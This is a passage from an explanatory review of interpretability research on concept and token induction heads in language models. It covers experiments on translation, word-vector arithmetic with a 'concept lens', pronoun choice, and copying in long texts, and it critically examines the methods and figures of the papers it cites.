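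Translation into English needs a separate explanation. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that matter when models translate whole sentences. To find "language heads", they gave the model examples whose answers were correct translations into a mixture of languages, then patched in each head's average output from normal examples. When they removed the top 1% of these heads from Gemma-3-12B, the model could no longer keep to a non-English target language, but it still wrote English when English was the target.

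English therefore seems to be the model's default output language. The French-English transplant could have turned the output English just by removing the signal for Russian, without adding one for English. Transplanting function vector heads from a Spanish-Italian prompt into a German-Russian one would test this. If the output turned English even though neither prompt contained English, that would confirm that English is the default.

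Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, also found that English comes first. In Gemma-3-4b, they patched whole hidden states at the last prompt token from translations the model did well into ones it did badly. A switch to English became possible at layers 15 and 16, the sentence's content arrived at layer 17, and the choice among non-English languages was settled only around layer 24. The order was the same in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. If function vector heads mostly act before the model settles on a particular non-English language, they could switch the output to English but have little effect on a choice between Chinese and Italian.

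But this can't be the whole explanation for Llama-2-7b. When Dumas and colleagues patched its entire hidden state at layers 12 to 16, the output switched to Italian. So the state already contained the output language by then, but the top function vector heads apparently carry too little of that information. This is plausible because the ranking averages over many tasks, most of which don't involve choosing a language. A ranking based on mixed-language examples, like the one Lasnier and colleagues used, would be more likely to find the heads that carry the output language.

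Interventions can also change the output language separately when the prompt has no language labels. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) used prompts of pairs such as "water → eau", from which the model had to infer the target language. Swapping a small subspace of the hidden state between prompts switched the output to the other language about two-thirds of the time, while swapping everything outside that subspace never did.

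Lasnier and colleagues also identified "translation heads", using examples whose answers were random sentences in the right language. Their top language heads and translation heads hardly overlapped. Adding the average outputs of about 1% of each kind made Gemma-3-12B translate nearly as well without instructions as with them, while either kind alone worked badly. The translation-head vectors worked almost as well when they came from a different pair of languages, but the language-head vectors had to match the target language.

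Translation heads differ from concept heads. Their vectors are averages over many sentences, so they can't contain the meaning of the sentence that the model is translating. They convey that the output should mean the same as the input. Translation therefore needs at least the word, the instruction to translate it and the target language. Concept heads supply the word, and function vector heads seem to supply the instruction and perhaps some of the information about the target language.

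### Why ablation can't separate the two sets

Removing function vector heads hurts performance on the vocabulary-list tasks that require more than exact copying, much as removing concept heads does. Based on these results alone, the two rankings could be imprecise ways of finding the same heads.

A drop in accuracy after ablation doesn't show whether the model has lost the word or the instruction to translate it. A transplant replaces the original information with different information, so the answer shows what changed. Transplanting the concept heads changes the word, while transplanting the function vector heads changes the language, at least with English. These different effects indicate that the two sets of heads are not the same group.

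The transplant doesn't fully explain the earlier ablation results, because removing the concept heads in Llama-2-7b also removed head 14.1, which ranks first as both a concept head and a function vector head. Llama-3-8b also has one head that ranks first on both measures by a large margin. Repeating the ablation with the shared head left in place would show how much of the damage to translation comes from removing the other concept heads.

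Head 14.1 was part of both transplants in Llama-2-7b because it appears in any top-k list of concept heads or function vector heads. Moving it with the concept heads did not change the output language from Chinese to Italian, and moving it with the function vector heads did not change the German word. Its output alone is evidently not enough to determine either the word or the language.

Across all heads, the concept copying and function vector scores have a weak positive correlation. The correlation is statistically significant in all four models and strongest in the Llama models, where outliers such as head 14.1 contribute a lot to it. Feucht and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of heads may be related but have distinct roles.

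Part of the relationship could come from how the concept copying score is measured. In the clean prompt, a name follows the random tokens, and a head might carry only the information that a name comes next. This would make "ax" more likely after "w" even if the head carried nothing about "waxwing". Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often contain information about the kind of output a task requires, so a strong function vector head could score well this way. To check, a researcher could patch in head 14.1's output from a prompt with a different name and see whether "ax" still becomes more likely.

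The "concept vectors" in *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) represent the relation that a prompt's examples demonstrate, in a form that varies little with the prompt's format. They are closer to function vectors than to the word meanings that concept induction heads copy. The paper's finding that concept vectors and function vectors come from different heads is therefore distinct from the finding that concept induction heads and function vector heads are separate.

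### Whether the meaning is neutral or leans toward English

The transplant carried "child" from a Spanish prompt into Chinese output, so the two languages must share at least part of the representation. Researchers disagree about whether such shared representations are neutral between languages or biased toward English, which dominates most models' training data.

Dumas and colleagues argue for a neutral representation. They considered two possibilities: the model might represent a concept separately from its language, or it might have one version of the concept for each language. In the simplest form of the first, the hidden state at the end of a word is a sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_\ell$. Averaging the states for the same word in $n$ prompts with different languages then keeps the concept intact:

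$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{\ell_i}$$

Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for "book" over five language pairs and patched the result into the French-Chinese prompt. This made the Chinese word for "book" more likely than patching in a state from a single pair did. Averaging over different examples for the same language pair did not help. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average over languages would have been a mixture that the model couldn't easily use. Averaging over languages gave the same benefit in several other models, including Llama-2-70b.

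Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) mostly answer yes to the question in their title, *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's hidden state directly into next-token probabilities, as if it came from the last layer. While Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the French nouns appeared. Grammatical words such as "du" did not pass through English in this way. The tendency varied by model. When writing Mandarin, Gemma-2-27b passed through English for 71% of words, while Aya-23-35B, which was trained on many more languages, did so for 41%.

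Schut and colleagues also steered four models toward particular words by adding vectors to their hidden states. Vectors made from English sentences generally worked better than vectors made from sentences in the output language. They argue that if the representation were universal, the language used to make the vector should hardly matter.

Neither experiment rules out the opposing view. The averaging result shows that languages share a representation, but that representation could still be closer to English than to Chinese. The logit lens expresses every hidden state as tokens, and in a mostly English vocabulary the nearest token to a neutral concept of water could well be "water". The steering result is better evidence that the representation is closer to English, but English vectors might also work better because the model has seen more English and represents its words with less noise.

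In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) compared English with other languages more directly. They repeated the concept patching on 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B and found that the shared representation emerged early in training. They tested one patch from a prompt that copied English words and another averaged over many language pairs that did not include English. When the output was English, the English patch was at first the most effective. When the output was Chinese or Russian, it did no better than the averaged patch and sometimes did worse.

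That is hard to reconcile with the representation being simply English. The comparison somewhat favors the average, though, because averaging over many prompts reduces noise and the English patch came from only one language pair. EuroLLM's training data was also at most half English, so the result may not hold for models trained on a larger share of English.

Körner and colleagues checked outputs by hand and found that some of the apparent gains from averaging came from choosing a different sense of an ambiguous word. For example, French "avocat" can mean "avocado" or "attorney", and the patch changed the answer from "avocado" to "attorney", which the answer key expected. Averaging over languages removes an ambiguity that exists only in French. This still requires a shared meaning, but it doesn't show that the model translates the averaged concept better.

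Results from Qian and Scherrer suggest that the two sides may partly be measuring different things. When they patched a state from a translation into English, the switch to English at layers 15 and 16 was equally strong whether the state came from the same sentence or an unrelated one, so the preference for English didn't depend on the content. The content began to matter at layer 17. On reading-comprehension questions, patching in the state from the same question in a language the model handled well gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while a state from an unrelated question never did much better than chance. A model could thus be biased toward English in what it is about to write and still represent meaning in a fairly language-neutral way.

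*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) takes a third position, that models work in the language of the input. For every language tested, GPT and Gemini models answered questions more accurately in the original language than in English translation. This is evidence that translating into English doesn't always help, but it is only indirect evidence about internal representations. Translation can lose information, so a model with language-neutral concepts could also do better on the original wording.

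Feucht and colleagues hypothesize that concept heads produce the same output for "waxwing" as for its Russian equivalent, "свиристель". They also expect the representations to be somewhat biased toward English. The transplant doesn't establish that the outputs are the same, because they could differ in ways that later layers ignore. Comparing the heads' outputs for the same word in many languages would be more informative than another transplant. If the outputs for Spanish and Japanese words were each closer to the English output than to each other, the copied meaning would be biased toward English even though the model can express it in Chinese.

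### Whether concept heads matter for few-shot learning in general

Translation from examples is one kind of few-shot learning, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that concept heads may matter more broadly for in-context learning than token heads do. They cite Yin and Steinhardt, who compared token induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models. This comparison supports the claim about token heads but does not test the claim about concept heads.

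Yin and Steinhardt gave the models ten examples of each of 19 tasks and removed between 1% and 20% of the heads. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy much more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Induction heads still seemed to matter somewhat, but heads' induction and function vector scores are correlated, so some of the removed heads were also strong function vector heads. When they kept the top 2% of function vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads that were not strong induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot.

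They also explain why earlier research attributed a larger role to induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads matter more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models, although the difference shrinks with scale. Copying helps a model predict a long document, where names and phrases recur, but helps much less when the answer isn't in the prompt.

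On their project page, Feucht and colleagues suggest that token heads matter little for few-shot tasks because exact copying is less useful there than the work of function vector heads and concept heads. This is reasonable, but Yin and Steinhardt never ranked heads by concept copying, so some of the damage they attribute to function vector heads could come from heads that also copy concepts. In Llama-2-7b, one of the 12 models Yin and Steinhardt studied, head 14.1 tops Feucht and colleagues' lists of both concept heads and function vector heads.

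The same kind of control would resolve this. Researchers could remove the top concept heads except those that are also strong function vector heads, then remove the top function vector heads except those that are also strong concept heads. If concept heads matter broadly, the first removal should lower accuracy on most tasks where the answer depends on the meaning of a word in the question, such as naming a country's capital. The drop might be smaller than on the vocabulary lists, where the model has to find the right word among ten. In a short few-shot prompt, the word is right before the answer, so other heads may be able to fetch it.

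A similar control might explain why removing token heads unexpectedly damaged translation in Pythia-6.9b. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads from the same model reduced few-shot accuracy little more than removing random heads did. Their tasks and head rankings differ from those of Feucht and colleagues, who also did not keep function vector heads in place when they removed token heads. If some of Pythia's top token heads also convey the task, removing them would harm translation even if the model didn't need exact copying for it. Repeating the ablation with those heads left in place would show whether Pythia's two routes are really fused.

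## Reading word meaning and spelling from the heads' weights

The ablation and transplant experiments used prompts that gave the model something to copy or translate. But if concept heads copy meaning, their value and output weights should extract meaning from any hidden state, even when there is nothing to copy. Feucht and colleagues therefore combined the weights of the top concept heads into a single matrix, the concept lens, and built a token lens from the top token heads in the same way.

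### Building a lens

A hidden state in Llama-2-7b is a list of 4,096 numbers. A head's value matrix reduces it to 128 numbers, and its output matrix expands those back to 4,096. The product of the two matrices, $W_O W_V$, gives the vector that the head would write if it put all its attention on that one position. The concept lens is the sum of these products over the top $k$ concept heads, $C_k$:

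$$L_{C_k} = \sum_{(l,h)\in C_k} W_O^{(l,h)}\, W_V^{(l,h)}$$

Multiplying a hidden state by this matrix approximates the combined output of the $k$ heads if they all attended only to that state. The result strongly reflects information that the heads usually copy and contains little or none of what they usually ignore. The token lens $L_{T_k}$ uses the top token heads instead.

Each lens uses 80 heads, the number at which the transplanted translations had worked best, so this number was not tuned to the tests below. The sum weights all 80 heads equally, even though head 14.1 scores far higher than the other concept heads.

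The lens's result would match the heads' real joint output only if all the heads were in the same layer. When the model runs, a head in layer 20 reads a later version of the hidden state than a head in layer 10, but the lens applies both to the same version. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) defend this mainly by arguing that summing over layers worked for function vectors. They suggest it works because the middle layers represent information in similar ways.

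### "Cardinals" in three contexts

The word "cardinals" (tokens "card" and "inals") can refer to a sports team, officials of the Catholic Church or birds. Feucht and colleagues put the word in a prompt for each sense, took the hidden state at "inals" in every layer, multiplied it by the concept lens and converted the result into tokens with the logit lens. These tokens related to sport, Catholicism or birds, depending on the prompt. In an example from Feucht's slides, the prompt mentions someone hearing cardinals and the lens gives "northern", as in the northern cardinal, a common North American songbird.

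The last token is the same in all three prompts, so the differences must come from the surrounding text. But three examples of one word aren't enough to tell how often the lens finds the right sense.

The logit lens on its own shows which token the model is about to predict, while the token lens shows the token the model has just read (Feucht, 2025).

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) also uses the name "Concept Lens", for a method that generates candidate phrases and ranks them by how well they match a hidden state. This method is unrelated to concept induction heads.

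### Athens − Greece + China

Feucht and colleagues used word analogies to test the lenses on more than a few examples. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that related words formed parallelograms in word2vec, their method for representing each word as a vector. The difference between "man" and "woman" was about the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", so king − man + woman was close to "queen".

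Llama-2-7b has no single stored vector for a word like "Athens", which it splits into two tokens, "Ath" and "ens". The test uses the hidden state at the word's last token instead.

1. Put the same phrase before every word in the task. For capitals it is "She travelled to", which tells the model that the word is a place.
2. Run the model on "She travelled to Athens" and save the hidden state at "ens" in a chosen layer. Do the same, in separate runs, for Greece, China, Beijing and every other country and capital in the task.
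3. Multiply each saved state by the concept lens.
4. Subtract the vector for Greece from the vector for Athens and add the vector for China.
5. Find the nearest vector among all the words in the task. The answer is correct if that word is Beijing.
6. Repeat for every pair of examples, and then for the other layers.

In symbols, the answer is correct if $L\,x_{\text{Beijing}}$ is the nearest neighbor of

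$$L\,x_{\text{Athens}} - L\,x_{\text{Greece}} + L\,x_{\text{China}}$$

For raw hidden states, $L$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing.

Word arithmetic on raw hidden states could fail because the states contain much besides meaning. If one direction in the hidden state recorded a word's first letter as a number, with A as 1 and B as 2, then Athens − Greece + China would give 1 − 7 + 3 = −3 along that direction, while Beijing would be at 2. The sum could then land far from Beijing because of spelling, even if it were right about geography.

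The lens is linear, so multiplying by it before or after the addition gives the same result. It leaves the original sum unchanged and alters only the final comparison, where differences that the concept heads filter out now have little effect on which word is nearest.

### Meaning tasks and spelling tasks

Nearest-neighbor accuracy was 80% with the concept lens and 47% with raw hidden states. The paper gives these figures next to the Athens example without naming a task. On the project page, Feucht and colleagues report a best accuracy of about 50% with raw hidden states for countries and capitals, so the figures are almost certainly for that task rather than an average over all tasks.

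On capitals, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model was when prompted with five examples. However, the candidate answers were only the countries and capitals in the task, not the model's whole vocabulary. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results also raises both figures slightly, though hardly enough to explain a 33-point gap.

The token lens did better where the two words differ mainly in how they are written, as in coding − code + dance = dancing. On that task, its accuracy was about 80%, compared with about 30% for raw states. The 14 tasks from the word2vec dataset include these:

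| Task | Example pair | What worked |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Athens, Greece | concept lens |
| Family words by gender | uncle, aunt | concept lens |
| Present participles | look, looking | token lens |
| Plurals of nouns | cow, cows | either lens |
| Verb endings | search, searches | token lens only |
| Adverbs | amazing, amazingly | no gain over summing all heads |
| Comparatives and superlatives | big, bigger | no gain over summing all heads |

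The contrast between nouns and verbs fits the two-route account well. The ending in "cows" changes the meaning of "cow", while the ending in "searches" only makes the verb agree with its subject. Feucht and colleagues say this may be why the concept lens works for nouns but not for verbs.

The phrase placed before each word matters for some tasks. Without "You will have to pay in", accuracy on currencies was much lower, perhaps because the model doesn't recognize a word like "real" as money when it stands alone. But accuracy on the capitals of common countries was slightly higher with no phrase.

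### Errors and tasks where neither lens helps

Feucht and colleagues found it odd that the arithmetic worked less well on seemingly simple tasks, such as participles, than on capitals. When it failed on those tasks, the nearest neighbor was often one of the words in the sum, which makes the errors hard to interpret.

One possible reason is that "code" and "coding" are already close together, so coding − code is a short vector. Adding it to "dance" may give a point that is still nearest to "dance". Excluding the input words from the candidates would prevent such errors but make the test too easy, because "dancing" could then be chosen just for being the closest remaining word to "dance", regardless of what coding − code contributed.

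Some relations, such as opposites, don't fit a parallelogram. If one vector $v$ led from any word to its opposite, it would have to lead from "possible" to "impossible" and also from "impossible" to "possible". Then $v = -v$, which is true only if $v$ is zero. Feucht and colleagues therefore did not expect the arithmetic to work on opposites. Their argument is less convincing if every pair goes from a word to its negated form, as "likely, unlikely" does, because the vector then only has to represent adding a negative prefix.

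They also tried the tasks that Todd and colleagues had used to find function vectors, and the arithmetic failed on many of them. In some tasks, several words share one answer. "Remember" and "rabbit" both begin with R, so adding the same vector to each could produce R only if the two words had identical vectors. The token lens was still much more accurate than raw states at finding first letters, perhaps because it brings words with similar spellings closer together. Other relations, such as that between a national park and its state, may be too complex to represent by adding a single vector.

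### Summing all the heads

To test whether any combination of attention weights would clean up the hidden states, Feucht and colleagues summed the matrices of all the heads in the model and used the result as a third lens. The concept or token lens was more accurate than this third lens on most of the word2vec tasks. The exceptions were the adverb, comparative and superlative tasks, all of which involve changing the form of an adjective.

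The two lenses also serve as controls for each other. Each uses 80 heads, so the number of heads can't explain why one is better on capitals and the other on participles. The difference might come from the layers, because the two sets of heads are distributed differently across them. The paper doesn't include a lens made from 80 other heads in the same layers as the concept heads, which would show whether the concept heads in particular are needed.

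### Whether meaning has its own subspace

Both lenses are full-rank, which means that neither removes any dimension completely. One head can pass on at most 128 dimensions, but 80 heads together could pass on up to 10,240, more than the model's 4,096. The concept lens therefore doesn't strictly isolate a subspace, a smaller set of dimensions that holds a word's meaning and excludes everything else, although Feucht and colleagues had expected it to.

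Many of those dimensions could still be too weak to matter. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits a lens into 4,096 parts ordered by strength:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{4096} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each part measures the hidden state along one direction $v_i$, scales the result by $\sigma_i$ and writes it along another direction $u_i$. Feucht and colleagues kept the $r$ strongest parts and set the rest to zero, using the best layer for each task. Accuracy held up with as few as 256 parts, one-sixteenth of the total.

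They conclude that the lenses in effect project hidden states onto a lower-dimensional subspace. But with so few words per task, 256 dimensions may be enough for almost any purpose. The word2vec currency task covers 30 countries, so it has at most 60 words, and even a random projection onto 256 dimensions would usually preserve the relative distances between 60 vectors to within several percent. Truncating the lens also didn't make it more accurate, as Feucht acknowledges in the slides, so the weak directions it removed were not adding much noise. The result is compatible with a compact subspace for meaning, but it would be stronger evidence for one if accuracy held up at a much smaller $r$, or if the strongest directions of the two lenses barely overlapped.

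### Evidence from weights and evidence from ablation

The ablation experiments can't show whether concept heads and token heads would extract different things from the same token, because the two kinds of head usually attend to different tokens. The arithmetic avoids this problem because both lenses multiply the same hidden state, at the last token of the word. The difference between their results must therefore come from the value and output weights.

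The analogy test also bears on whether a model without its concept heads fails to translate because it has lost the word or the instruction to translate. In this test, the model reads only a short phrase and a word, with no instruction. The concept heads' weights still reveal how Athens relates to Greece, so they evidently extract meaning.

However, a lens can't show that the model uses the information the lens extracts. The ablations and transplants are better evidence of that, and they cover more models. The arithmetic comes from a short workshop paper on Llama-2-7b alone, and Feucht and colleagues have released code only for that model. Pythia-6.9b would be a good model to test next, because if its two routes are partly fused, its concept lens and token lens should do well on much the same tasks.

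### Whether the model does such arithmetic itself

The experimenter subtracts Greece from Athens, but there is separate evidence that models do something similar themselves. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters on tasks that included capitals, capitalization and past tense. For a variety of these tasks, a key part of the mechanism was a vector added to the hidden state, usually by the feed-forward layers. In GPT2-Medium, for instance, adding such a vector to the state for Poland made the model output "Warsaw".

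Feucht and colleagues speculate that this may be the same vector as Athens − Greece after the concept lens. The additions happen in the middle to late layers, after the concept heads have copied the word. Later feed-forward layers could therefore have learned to work on the concept heads' output. Nobody appears to have compared the two vectors directly. If they point in the same direction in one model, adding Athens − Greece to the hidden state for Poland should also make that model write "Warsaw".

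## Tests of the two routes on other tasks

Feucht and colleagues tested their heads mainly on copying and translation. In 2026, other researchers applied the two-route idea to new tasks, including pronouns, sentences with "or" and abstract patterns. Some used a similar method to search for heads, while others reused the published heads or compared their own findings with the original account.

### Choosing a pronoun

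*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, by Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, is the fullest of these tests. It examines how models choose between pronouns, using texts that follow a three-part template.

1. One person appears with a pronoun: "The technician thought that he had been having a bad day."
2. Another person appears with a different pronoun: "The customer felt energetic; she had slept deeply."
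3. A gap refers back to the first person: "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair."

The answer is "he". People almost never get this wrong, but models often choose "she". The researchers compared only the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they", each a single token.

A model could use the pronoun that the text gives the technician, repeat the most recent pronoun, or pick the one it associates with technicians from its training. Trinley and colleagues swapped parts of hidden states between prompts and found evidence of all three. The parts for the technician's own pronoun and for the stereotype overlapped, while the part for the most recent pronoun was largely separate. A weighted mixture of the three closely reproduced the models' pronoun probabilities, with a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995 on a scale from 0 to 1. In most models, leaving out the technician's own pronoun hardly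 changed the fit, so these models' choices mostly followed the most recent pronoun and the stereotype.

The researchers then matched these mechanisms to the two routes. Concept-level copying retrieves the occupation and its pronoun as a unit, and token-level copying repeats the latest pronoun.

"Concept" has a looser meaning here than it did originally. Unlike "waxwing", "he" is a single token, so copying the token is the same as copying the whole word, and the two routes differ only in which earlier pronoun they copy. A model that associates technicians with men can write "he" even if the word never appears in the text, so the stereotype isn't a form of copying.

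### Finding and removing the pronoun heads

To find the heads, Trinley and colleagues patched one head at a time at the last token, using 50 texts for each kind of copying. In the concept-level search, the clean prompt has the order shown above, and the corrupted prompt puts the customer's sentence first. A head's score is the change in the log-probability of the technician's pronoun when its clean output replaces its corrupted one:

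$$\Delta(h) = \log P_{\text{patched}}(\text{he}) - \log P_{\text{corrupt}}(\text{he})$$

The token-level search exchanges the two prompts and measures the customer's pronoun, "she".

The researchers then zeroed the outputs of more and more heads at the last token of the clean prompt, starting with the highest-scoring heads, and measured accuracy on 50 other texts. All six models were instruction-tuned.

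| Model | Concept-level heads removed | Accuracy | Token-level heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 → 0.16 | 72 | 0.80 → 0.44 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 → 0.16 | 41 | 0.34 → 0.08 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 → 0.70 | 61 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 → 0.30 | 1 | 0.46 → 0.90 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 49 | 0.80 → 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 21 | 0.48 → 0.76 |

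Removing the same number of random heads instead of the concept-level heads lowered performance by at most 7 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing random heads lowered performance as much as removing the chosen ones, so the search found no important heads in that model. Trinley and colleagues conclude that a few heads do the concept-level copying in most models, while many weak heads share the token-level copying.

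The search may not have found the heads it was designed to find. In Feucht and colleagues' corrupted prompt, the word to copy is missing, so a head that copies it must produce different outputs in the two runs. Here both prompts contain the same sentences in a different order. A head that always retrieved the technician's pronoun would write "he" in both runs, so patching it would change nothing. The heads that score high are those that favor "he" more when the technician comes first, perhaps because they copy the first pronoun in the text or suppress the latest one. Testing a text about three people, with the technician in the middle, would distinguish these possibilities.

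The token-level search has a worse problem. Its clean prompt ends with the technician's sentence, so a head that copies the latest pronoun would output "he". Patching that output into the other prompt should make "she" less likely and give the head a negative score. If the researchers ran the search as they describe it, it would have missed the heads it was meant to find, which could explain why no clear group of token-level heads emerged.

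### Whether the pronoun routes compete

Removing token-level heads raised accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Trinley and colleagues take this as a sign that the two routes compete. When the token route is weaker, they argue, the model stops repeating the most recent pronoun and chooses the right one.

That explanation requires the two routes to favor different pronouns, but in the published clean prompt for token-level copying, "he" is both the right answer and the latest pronoun. If accuracy means choosing "he", removing heads that copy the latest pronoun shouldn't raise accuracy. If it means choosing "she", which the paper lists as the target, the rise means the model made more mistakes. The explanation would work if the test had used texts that end with the customer's sentence and counted "he" as correct.

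The concept-level results are better evidence of competition. Without 11 of its heads, OLMo-2-1B chose the right pronoun in only 8 of 50 texts, while guessing among three pronouns would get about 17 right. Something in the model seems to push it toward a wrong pronoun, probably the most recent one. Counting which wrong pronouns it chose would test this.

Some of the numbers also need checking. For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper reports a rise of 0.40, but the accuracies beside it differ by 0.28. For OLMo-2-7B, it reports a drop of 0.36, but the accuracies differ by 0.26. The number of removed heads varies from 1 to 72, and the paper doesn't state a rule for choosing it. Choosing it after seeing the accuracies would exaggerate the effects.

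Llama-3.1-8B's four-point drop amounts to two of the 50 texts. The drops in the smaller OLMo models and Qwen2.5-7B are too large to be chance. But the texts in the concept-level test are much easier than those in the researchers' broader sample of texts with a second person. OLMo-2-1B was right on 42.8% of the broader sample and Llama-3.1-8B on 51.2%, compared with 94% and 100% on the concept-level test before any heads were removed. Heads that matter for these easy texts may matter less for the ones that models get wrong.

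### Parallel routes that disagree

Competition is compatible with Feucht and colleagues' picture of two parallel routes. Both kinds of heads add their outputs to the same residual stream, so the outputs reinforce each other when they promote the same token, as in copying English words, and compete when they promote different ones. In dual-route theories of reading, irregular words like "yacht" cause the same kind of conflict.

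Translation should produce such conflicts constantly. In translating from French to English, for example, copying tokens would repeat the French word, while copying its meaning would lead to the English one. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) found that a model often copied words instead of translating them early in training. They trained the model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, on nine languages, saved it every 185 million tokens and tested it on single-word translation. After 9.5 billion tokens, it could repeat words with 94% accuracy. Around then, up to 56% of its translation answers were wrong copies, either of the word to translate or of a word from the examples. At about 11 billion tokens, it first translated words that share no tokens with their translations, and wrong copies then became steadily rarer.

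Sometimes the two processes mixed. When asked to translate the German word "irrtümlich" ("mistaken") into French, the model wrote "irréparable" instead of "erroné". It copied the first token, "irr", and then completed it as a French word with the wrong meaning.

Körner and colleagues also traced the copying to the value weights of the attention heads in the first three layers. Doubling these weights in the final model nearly tripled wrong copying. Halving them reduced copying of the source word but also lowered translation accuracy by less than 4 points. The loss was mainly on words where copying tokens gives the right answer, such as "incorrectamente", which is the same in Spanish and Portuguese. If token copying had been the only obstacle to correct translation, accuracy should have risen, so the model apparently made other mistakes instead. The intervention changed whole layers, so it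 can't show what individual token or concept heads contribute.

### Translation in newer models

Newer models also show signs of copying when their translation mechanism fails. When Lasnier and colleagues set the outputs of translation heads to zero in Gemma-3-12B and asked it to translate from English, it often repeated the source sentence and at other times translated it poorly. A verbatim route taking over would produce such repetition. However, these heads carry only the instruction to preserve meaning, and the researchers did not check whether token induction heads produced the repetition. Removing both sets of heads would test that.

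*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) found that removing the heads most important for translation lowered two models' translation quality in all eight target languages, by about twice as much as removing random heads did. Removing these heads also made the models worse at judging whether sentences were acceptable and at multiple-choice questions in a single language. This fits the idea that heads for meaning are used in many tasks, as the concept heads were for synonyms and antonyms. It is weaker evidence for a separate route, because removing random heads also lowered translation quality.

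### Repeating a word after "or"

In *France or Spain or Germany or France*, Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026) studied a kind of sentence that looks redundant, using heads that Feucht and colleagues had identified in Llama-2-7b. For example, "She will go to France or Spain, or perhaps to Germany or France" names France twice for no apparent reason, but it sounds natural if she might study philosophy in France or Spain, or mathematics in Germany or France.

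When an earlier sentence set up two such pairs, 72% of people completed the later sentence with the repeated word. After a plain list of the same countries, only 28% did. Most of the larger models that Boguraev and colleagues tested also repeated the word after the pairs but not after the list.

They then measured where nine induction heads attended as Llama-2-7b was about to write the last word. The heads attended strongly to the second "France" after the paired sentence, but not after the plain list. They also attended to it much less when the earlier sentence had "France or Germany" instead of "Germany or France".

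The ordinary induction rule explains all of this. After "Germany or", a token head copies whatever followed "Germany or" earlier. That is "France" in the matching order, something else or nothing in the reversed order, and nothing in a list without "or". So the heads may have nothing to copy after the list, rather than suppressing a redundant word as the researchers suggest.

Reversing the order made no significant difference to people, who repeated the word 62% of the time in the matching order and 58% in the reversed one. People's choices seem to depend more on meaning, and the model's more on wording. However, every country name in the model test was a single token, and Boguraev and colleagues removed no heads, so the experiment can't show whether concept heads help or whether the model needs the nine heads.

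### Finding an earlier passage in a long text

On ordinary prose, attention heads sometimes do more than match the preceding tokens. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B on passages from novels. Sixteen heads, all in layers 12 to 22, were especially good at choosing which earlier occurrence of a word to copy from. Oskin compared their choices with a rule that picks the occurrence with the longest matching run of preceding tokens. In about a tenth of the cases where the heads suggested a token, they were right and the rule was wrong. For instance, the heads completed "to pay the" with "coach", which had followed "to tell the" earlier in the same scene. In nearly four-fifths of the cases where only the heads were right, the chosen passage shared no preceding token with the current one.

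The heads evidently use some information about content to select where to copy from. Oskin considers the results consistent with two routes but did not remove any heads. The heads copy the token that came next, so they could be token induction heads that are better at finding the place to copy from.

At long distances, the search seems to need an exact word match. When a question repeated a key word from a passage 32,000 tokens back, Mistral-7B answered correctly about nine times in ten. When the question used a description instead, such as "the pet" for "the cat", the model almost never answered correctly. Descriptions worked when the passage was only a thousand tokens back.

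This isn't evidence against a meaning route, because it concerns how a model finds a word, not what it copies from that word. In the vocabulary-list task, the model finds the French word by matching the number 10 exactly and then copies the word's meaning. Testing a long vocabulary list would show whether translation also works over long distances when the model has a number to match.

### Repetition heads and human brain data

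In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues compared attention heads with recordings of human brain activity. People completed sequences of icons, and models completed text versions such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the next word should be "risk". In Llama-3.1-70B, some of the heads whose outputs most resembled the recordings attended to repeated items. The researchers called these repetition heads and then searched the whole model for heads with a similar attention pattern.

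Removing the 130 closest matches lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 65.0%, a loss of 11 of the 200 sequences. The model's representation of the abstract pattern did not get worse, and its similarity across two question formats rose slightly, from 0.401 to 0.427. That similarity fell by 0.017 on average when the researchers removed sets of 25 random heads, chosen to do about as much damage to the model's predictions. A classifier could still identify the pattern every time, but it was also perfect after every other removal, so the test was too easy to detect small losses.

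The result resembles a separation between repeating something and representing it, but the "concept" in this experiment is a pattern such as AAABAAAB, unrelated to the meaning of "hat" or "risk". The repetition heads are named for where they attend, and nobody has measured whether they copy tokens. Scoring them with Feucht and colleagues' method would show how many are token induction heads.

### Reciting text from training

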